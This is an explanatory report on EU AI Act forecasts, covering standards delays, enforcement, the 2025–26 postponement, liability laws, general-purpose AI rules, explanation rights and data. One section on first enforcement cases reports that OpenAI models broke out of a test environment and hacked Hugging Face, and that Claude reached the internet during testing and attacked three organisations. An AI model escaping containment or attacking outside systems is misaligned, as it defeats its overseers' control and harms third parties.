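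In October 2025 the two bodies adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional. They wanted a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the key standards would be ready by the end of 2026. This made sense if speed was the main problem, but a smaller group leaves less room for the outsiders whose absence worried the critics.

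Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers only quality management systems, so the company behind the hiring tool can use it to organise its work, but not to find out how accurate or unbiased the tool must be.

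The delay is the best evidence for the scholars' forecast. If standards were as voluntary in practice as they are on paper, lawmakers could have let the duties start and told companies to follow the Act's text. The Act also let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if no harmonised standards appeared, but lawmakers postponed the duties instead.

However, standards bodies share the rule-making with others. The Commission's own guidelines determine which recruitment tools are high-risk, and outside experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models. The forecast was still right about the requirements for high-risk systems, which made up most of the 2021 draft.

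### Were the national authorities ready?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also predicted that enforcement would probably be even weaker than under the GDPR. Under the draft, national authorities would learn about problems mainly from companies. A supermarket chain that noticed a fault in the hiring tool would tell the software company, which would tell the authority. Rejected applicants had no right to complain, although complaints had produced many of the most important GDPR cases. Only companies with duties under the Act could challenge an authority's decision, so nobody could take an authority to court for doing too little.

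They also doubted that product-safety inspectors were suited to the work. The same authorities that check lifts and toys would have to look for deepfakes on social networks and examine software that decides who gets welfare payments. These authorities, unlike data protection authorities, did not have to be independent of their governments. The Commission expected enforcement to need between one and 25 extra full-time staff in each country, which the scholars called "dangerously optimistic". The top of that range is only four more than the 21 technical specialists Ireland's data protection authority had in 2020.

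In June 2021 the EU's own data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, agreed that rights were missing and called the lack of any reference to affected people a "blind spot". That November, more than a hundred civil society groups asked for rights to complain and seek redress.

Lawmakers acted on some of the criticism. The adopted Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. Consumer organisations can also bring collective cases. The critics were right about the draft, but it would be unfair to score their forecast as though the final law had the same gap.

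Their doubts about capacity have held up better. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, it said the main obstacles included delays in naming the authorities and the bodies that carry out outside assessments. World Commerce Review reported in 2026 that countries had still named few assessment bodies and that certification was taking nine to 24 months. If an employer illegally used a tool to analyse a job applicant's emotions in an interview, and the country had no authority, the applicant could still have gone to court but would have had nowhere to send a complaint under the Act.

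The scholars had also feared the opposite, that one EU law would stop countries from making stricter rules. The final text lets governments keep or adopt laws that protect workers better. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel now thinks 27 different ways of enforcing the Act are a bigger threat to the single market than 27 sets of rules.

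The staffing estimate can't be tested yet, because most of the work won't start until the high-risk duties apply. Until then, a small office may be enough.

### Why did the EU postpone the high-risk duties?

The idea of delaying the Act spread in the spring of 2025. The code of practice for general-purpose models missed its deadline of 2 May, and the standards were late too. Poland, which then chaired Council meetings, reportedly proposed postponing parts of the Act. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Hints at Delaying the AI Act* (2025) explained that the Commission could do this with a short law that "stops the clock". The Commission formally proposed a delay in November.

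Observers have suggested that missing preparation, industry lobbying, American trade pressure and the EU's new concern with competitiveness contributed to the delay. World Commerce Review concludes that public sources can't show how much each mattered. But the order of events and the contents of the Omnibus narrow the possibilities.

The European Union's legislators officially attributed the delay to missing preparation, writing in the amending law that it had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Their choice of which duties to delay fits that explanation, since they postponed the requirements that depend on standards and kept the original dates for the general-purpose AI duties, which don't depend on them.

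The length of the delay fits too. The Commission has to review each standard before publishing its reference, and the first review took three months. If the remaining standards were ready in December 2026 and their reviews took as long, companies would have them by about March 2027, only nine months before the new deadline.

Large technology companies did lobby, as did the European executives who had asked for a two-year pause. But the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Meta, started on time. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Act from timelines to tensions* (2025), Poland's proposal concerned these rules, in case the code of practice was not finished in time. The code came out ten weeks late, but the duties still began in August. The large companies did gain something, because providers of generative systems got a few extra months to mark the output of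 existing products. Lobbyists for manufacturers and smaller software firms won more.

The evidence that American pressure caused the delay is weaker. Bird & Bird reported that Washington was already urging the EU in mid-2025 to ease its rules. But the best-known threat, in which the American commerce secretary linked tariff relief to digital rules, was reported on 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the delay, so it can't have caused the proposal, though it might have influenced the later votes. In April 2026 another senior American official blamed the Digital Markets Act for 90% of the problems in cooperation with the EU on AI. The EU fined Google €890 million under that law on 23 July 2026, four days before the Omnibus took effect, and President Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. If the Commission had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would probably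 have started by easing the law Washington disliked most.

Concern about competitiveness best explains the rest of the package. The European Commission began its explanation of the proposal with its wider programme to strengthen the economy and lighten burdens on business. Late standards don't explain the softer duties on AI literacy or the extension of small-firm concessions to somewhat larger firms. But this agenda changed little of the Act's substance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only given itself more time.

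The missing standards explain why lawmakers had to act on the high-risk duties and roughly how long a delay they chose. The political mood made postponement more attractive than alternatives such as having the Commission write the specifications. The two causes overlap, because companies' own experts do much of the work in standards committees.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office could use its powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and did so within four weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models about how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies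 how they complied with EU copyright rules. Many of them had published only brief summaries of their training data, or none.

A request for information is the Commission's mildest enforcement step. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order a company to take specific measures, and in the end fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover.

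The first serious test concerns two incidents from that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By early October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily supplied to be insufficient.

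In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

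The companies have a plausible legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to them. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies are right, the Act does little to regulate some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, which come before anyone outside the company can use it.

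The Commission has not fined anyone under the AI Act. National authorities have been able to punish banned practices since August 2025, but no fine was widely known by December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as the first test, which suggests that no national authority had brought a prominent case. A small fine could have gone unnoticed, because each country publishes its own decisions. France fined Google €50 million under the GDPR within eight months of when the law began to apply, though the GDPR gave authorities far more to enforce than the AI Act's eight bans.

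So far the AI Office looks quicker than the critics of 2021 would have expected. One office supervises all the general-purpose models, so there is no equivalent of Ireland's queue of cases or the disputes between national authorities over draft decisions. But Ireland also opened inquiries into large companies early, and those inquiries then took years. In the autumn, three organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, wrote to EU leaders to ask for full use of the enforcement powers, including fines. They noted that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected to self-assessment for high-risk systems on similar grounds five years earlier.

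### What became of the companion laws

The Commission presented the AI Act as one of a group of laws. Four of the others that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius listed in 2021 had passed by mid-2023: the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Data Governance Act and a new machinery regulation. The Commission had also announced liability rules for who pays when an AI system does harm, but these were less successful.

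The EU updated its product liability law in 2024. The law now clearly covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data, but it doesn't help a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her age.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped a person rejected by an AI tool win damages. That person would normally have to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault led to the rejection, which is very difficult without seeing how the tool works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the company's fault led to the tool's result. In February 2025 the Commission announced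 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

The Commission gave up on the ePrivacy Regulation at the same time. It had proposed that law in January 2017, hoping it would take effect with the GDPR in May 2018. Most Commission proposals become law, but forecasters who treated the whole package as certain were overconfident.

### The verdicts

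The Council's December 2023 statement came after the main period. The table includes it because the date it gave proved only partly right, even though negotiators had already settled the text.

| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first standards will appear in 2024–2025, when the Act starts to apply | European Commission, April 2021 | Official target stated as a forecast | The first one took effect in October 2026, and the high-risk duties have not started | Wrong |
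| The debate on the Act will last until 2023 | People concerned about long-term AI risk, early 2022 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 | Right |
| The Act should apply from 2026 | Council of the EU, December 2023 | Official target stated as a forecast | Transparency duties started in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties | Right in direction only |
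| Standards bodies will do the real rule-making | Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, July 2021 | Reading of the legal text | Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties largely because standards were missing | Right |
| Enforcement will probably be even more lacklustre than under the GDPR | Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, July 2021 | Argument from enforcement capacity | Many authorities were late, but lawmakers added a right to complain, and the main duties start in December 2027 | Not yet due |
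| Enforcement will need one to 25 extra staff in each country | European Commission, April 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Most of the work starts with the high-risk duties | Not yet due |
| The EU will adapt its liability rules to AI | European Commission, April 2021 | Official target stated as a forecast | Product liability now covers software, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive | Right in direction only |

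## Did forecasters foresee how AI itself would change?

The duties for general-purpose models, which started on time, were not in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Most forecasters of those years pictured AI as a program trained on past records to make one kind of decision, such as a hiring tool that learns from old applications to rank new ones. Three common assumptions fitted that picture: that lawmakers could regulate AI by its intended use, that duties to explain decisions would rule out neural networks, and that whoever held the most personal data would lead in AI.

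### A law sorted by purpose

The Commission called its proposed rules future-proof, and they did allow for some change. The preamble, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) reproduces with amendments, says the definition of AI should have "the flexibility to accommodate future technological developments". The Commission could update a list of AI techniques and add high-risk uses within eight areas such as employment and policing. It had therefore planned for new ways of building AI and for new uses, but not for products without a specific intended use.

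The scheme depended on a system's "intended purpose". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces this idea to product safety law and quotes the Act's definition, "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This approach works for a lift or a heart monitor because the manufacturer knows what the product is for.

Suppose the software company builds its hiring tool on another company's language model. Under the 2021 draft, the software company would have had to check the training data for bias and document how the system worked. But the model's developer chose most of that data and might refuse to describe it. The developer would have had no high-risk duties, because it never intended the model for hiring. And if a recruiter pasted 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asked for the best five, the chatbot would be used for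 high-risk work that its provider had never intended or tested it for.

### The warnings before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, sent the Commission its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The institute predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", OpenAI's 2020 language model. It asked for a risk assessment of all a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, not just the few purposes the provider had chosen to state.

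Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers in Cambridge and Valencia, described the legal problem more precisely in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They imagined a company adapting a general language model for legal or medical decisions. The draft did not make clear whether that company or the model's developer had to meet the requirements, and they warned that this could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to resolve this before such systems dominated the market.

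The Council, under Slovenia's presidency, took up the problem in November 2021 and resolved it in the developers' favour. Under its text, general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, and selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements". Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) explains that duties would arise only when someone combined such a system with a high-risk application. The Council's text also mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images, a year before ChatGPT made the term familiar.

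In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) disputed the Commission's description of the law as future-proof and argued that it had to cover general-purpose systems. By then France held the Council presidency and had reversed the Slovenian position. The table shows how the rules developed.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
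| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency | Exempt |
| May 2022 | French presidency | Some high-risk duties for systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" |
| December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | Similar duties, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk |

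Under the French text, developers "should cooperate, as appropriate, with final providers" so that these companies, which built on the developers' systems, could comply (Council of the EU, 2022). For the hiring tool, the developer would have had to tell the software company what it needed to know.

Commenting on a later version, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though people could use its abilities in high-risk ways. That is a fair description under a law based on use, and it shows why the original approach suited developers. In October 2022, ten civil society groups argued in an open letter that developers should have to meet obligations before release. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes their reasoning that only a handful of companies made these systems, all with ample resources.

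The Council of the EU adopted its position a week after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it much. The strictest rules came later. Parliament wrote its separate regime in 2023, and late that year the Council's presidency concluded that a central AI Office, rather than national authorities, needed to supervise compliance with the new duties.

### Did the technology overtake the law?

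Two lawyers at DLA Piper, writing for the FII Institute in June 2026, argue that the EU spent years drafting rules for "old-fashioned" AI that did one job under the control of an IT department. They say that when generative AI arrived midway through the negotiations, lawmakers "shoehorned" new sections into the bill instead of starting again. They add that the Act treated chatbots outside high-risk areas as a typical lower-risk use, whereas people now blame them for copyright infringement, lost jobs and psychosis.

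*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) presents the opposite view. Uuk concedes that the proposal had a gap, but points out that people spotted it early and lawmakers closed it before adopting the law. The Act also created the AI Office, an institution that can keep adjusting. The office employs more than 125 people, and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to new dangers. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these provisions, so he has a stake in their success. A law firm that advises AI companies likewise has a stake in the debate about the companies' burdens.

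Both accounts are largely right, because the lawyers are judging the design and Uuk is judging the legislative process. Uuk gives the Slovenian presidency too much credit for suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, since the treatment it proposed was an exemption. The lawyers make generative AI sound like more of a surprise than it was, judging by the Council's drafts.

Timing helped the EU too. If lawmakers had kept to the Commission's timetable, they would have finished in the second half of 2022, before or just after ChatGPT appeared. The Act would then probably have contained the Council's weaker rules for general-purpose AI, or none. The slow negotiations made the forecasts about the starting date wrong, but they gave Parliament time to write better rules.

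The repair has its own weaknesses. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared it to fitting a square peg into a round hole. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, found that the chains of companies behind AI products were already more complex than the Act anticipated. The duties for systemic risk also depend on a 2023 threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so the threshold is a good test of Uuk's argument.

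In 2021, Clarke and colleagues suggested letting the Commission add high-risk areas beyond the original eight, such as digital assistants that offer medical, legal or financial advice. Lawmakers did not adopt the suggestion, so adding a new area still requires new legislation.

### Would the duty to explain outlaw neural networks?

In January 2018 the American computer scientist Pedro Domingos tweeted that the GDPR would require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal". Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. A network's output depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it produced a particular output. The tweet came before the main period, but the same argument appeared in later warnings.

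Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) collected replies to the claim that the GDPR would make deep learning illegal. The cardiologist Eric Topol joked that human intelligence would be illegal too, since it can't be explained. Thomas Dinsmore, of the software company Cloudera, argued that having to explain a decision need not affect how data scientists train their models. Synced concluded that the GDPR would not outlaw deep learning, but it also attributed to Article 22 a "right to explanation" that the text of Article 22 does not state.

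Article 22 covers only automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and it usually lets people contest the ones it permits. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. The binding duty, in Articles 13 to 15, is to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules don't affect uses of neural networks such as translating a menu, which involve no decision of this kind.

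The argument came up again in 2021, when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that the transparency rules in the draft AI Act would be "very harmful to Europe". Techzine's *Ex-Google CEO says EU's AI bill is a big setback for Europe* reports that he objected because the draft required AI systems to explain themselves, which they can't always fully do. He was then chairing an American government commission on AI, but said he spoke only for himself.

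Schmidt read the draft too broadly. Article 13 applied only to high-risk systems, which had to be transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The supermarket chain would have needed to know what a score of 62 meant and when not to trust it. The draft gave a rejected applicant no right to an explanation.

### What the court requires

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since decided two cases about credit scores. The first began when a bank refused a woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because these were trade secrets. It also said that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

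The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the decision, and the bank would have that duty without the information to fulfil it. Automated scoring of this kind is therefore illegal unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

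That is stricter than many companies had hoped, but it applies equally to a one-line formula and a neural network. It could also affect the hiring tool, because a decision may not count as human if the recruiter almost always follows the ranking.

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle what an explanation must contain. The second case settled that question. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her score was apparently good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

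According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Helbing concludes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that companies have no general duty to disclose their algorithms.

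A company can often meet much of this requirement without understanding the whole network. Suppose the hiring tool gives an applicant 58 points and the cut-off is 60. The software company changes "two years' experience" to "three", runs the tool again and gets 63. It can then tell the applicant that another year of experience would have been enough. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018) had already distinguished explaining a whole model, which may be very hard, from explaining one decision, which is easier. It mentioned LIME, a method for explaining single decisions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the copies closest to the original. The formula's weights show roughly which facts mattered most to the applicant's score.

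Domingos's worry is still partly valid, because LIME's formula is only an approximation and the court asked for the principles "actually applied". The problem is greater if the tool uses a language model to read whole CVs, because a model asked to justify its ranking can write plausible reasons that had little to do with the result. Domingos later made a more moderate claim, telling D'Cunha in an interview for *GDPR Quite Harmful, Despite Its Good Intention* that requiring explanations was incompatible with "some of the best machine learning methods". That could still prove true for some uses, but in the SCHUFA case the obstacle was commercial secrecy rather than a lack of understanding of how the system worked.

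The AI Act now includes its own right to explanation, which lawmakers added after the 2021 draft. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people affected by most Annex III systems ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This requires less disclosure about the inside of the model than Schmidt feared. In November 2024, a court in Sofia referred questions about the article to the CJEU in a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel and a customer (CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025)). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote that neither of the two cases then pending could succeed on that basis yet.

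### Did the owners of personal data win?

The belief that personal data would decide the race made sense for the AI of the 2010s. A bank needed records of past loans to predict defaults, and more records usually gave it a better model. Chivot and Castro's forecasts about the GDPR relied on this reasoning. Around 2021, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that data policies had "a significant bearing" on a country's capacity to benefit from machine learning.

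Language models changed which data mattered most. A developer trains one by having it predict the next piece of text, so nearly any text works and nobody has to label it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mainly on a public archive of web pages, along with books and Wikipedia. Google and Facebook knew far more about individual people, but OpenAI and later Anthropic built some of the strongest models without having a search engine or a social network. Mistral's models ranked near the top among open models, even though the GDPR had applied to the company since its founding.

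Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one), or C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the parameters and D the tokens. Under a rule of thumb from 2022, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so C ≈ 120N². By this rough calculation, a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have about 290 billion parameters and need 5.8 trillion tokens. A million CVs of 700 tokens each would supply about 0.01% of that. A company mostly needs a huge collection of ordinary text and enough chips to process it.

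Some people had noticed this in time. Whittaker and Suchman (2021), in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the AI boom since about 2010 to greater computing power and "massive troves of web data", which had revived decades-old techniques. Computing power costs money, so the American lead in investment mattered a great deal. A small number of experienced researchers, such as Mistral's founders, can make good use of computing power. Schmidt has also shifted his emphasis towards it. After the Paris summit of February 2025, he blamed both restrictive rules and the structure of European markets, according to ITPro's *'Europe could do it, but it's chosen not to do it'*. A year later, he was calling for urgent investment in computing infrastructure and open-source models, according to Capacity's *Ex-Google CEO warns Europe risks AI dependence on US and China* (2026).

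Privacy law still mattered. Public web text is full of names and personal details, so the GDPR covers much of it, and Italy's action against ChatGPT showed that a regulator could use the law to stop a product. Private and semi-private text also has value. Meta spent almost a year satisfying regulators before it trained on Europeans' public posts, which suggests the posts were useful to it. Private and semi-private text may become more important as developers use up the good public text.

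The case is strongest for narrower systems. A program that finds tumours needs scans with known diagnoses, which web text cannot replace. Models for credit, fraud and advertising also need specialised data, and the fall in data storage after the GDPR probably harmed all these systems more than it harmed language models. The EU has partly accepted this point for medicine. In 2025 it adopted a law that will give researchers and companies controlled access to health records, mostly from 2029.

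Domingos was also right that purposes are hard to foresee. Like Chivot and Castro, he objected to the GDPR's limits on reusing data for new purposes, because the best uses are "often unforeseen". General-purpose models are the extreme example, since their developers can't list in advance everything that people will do with them. The Commission nevertheless based the AI Act on purposes too.

### The verdicts

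We read the Commission's claim that the law was future-proof in its plainest sense, which is that the law should not need a new set of rules when the technology changes. It needed new rules before it was adopted. Shrishak and Uuk's warning came just after the main period, but the table includes it because it directly contradicts the Commission's claim.

| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
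|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's rules are future-proof | European Commission, April 2021 | Assumption about the technology | Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models before adopting the Act | Wrong |
| Future AI systems will be even more general than GPT-3 | Future of Life Institute, August 2021 | Assumption about the technology | Chatbots now handle text, images and code, and companies build many products on one model | Right |
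| General-purpose systems will probably become increasingly important in the AI industry | Clarke and colleagues, August 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | They became the industry's main products | Right |
| The Act will not be future-proof unless it regulates general-purpose AI | Shrishak and Uuk, June 2022 | Reading of the legal text | The adopted Act regulates it | Condition not met |
| The GDPR will make deep learning illegal | Domingos, January 2018 | Reading of the legal text | The court requires an understandable account of the decision, not of the whole network | Wrong |
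| The GDPR will not outlaw deep learning | Synced, January 2018 | Reading of the legal text | Companies still use it lawfully, though automated decisions about people need an exception | Right |
| The AI Act's transparency rules will be very harmful to Europe | Schmidt, 2021 | Assumption about the technology | The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | Not yet due |
| Data policy has a significant bearing on a country's capacity to benefit from machine learning | Atlantic Council, about 2021 | Assumption about the technology | It mattered more for medicine and credit than for language models, but "significant" has no measure | Cannot be scored |
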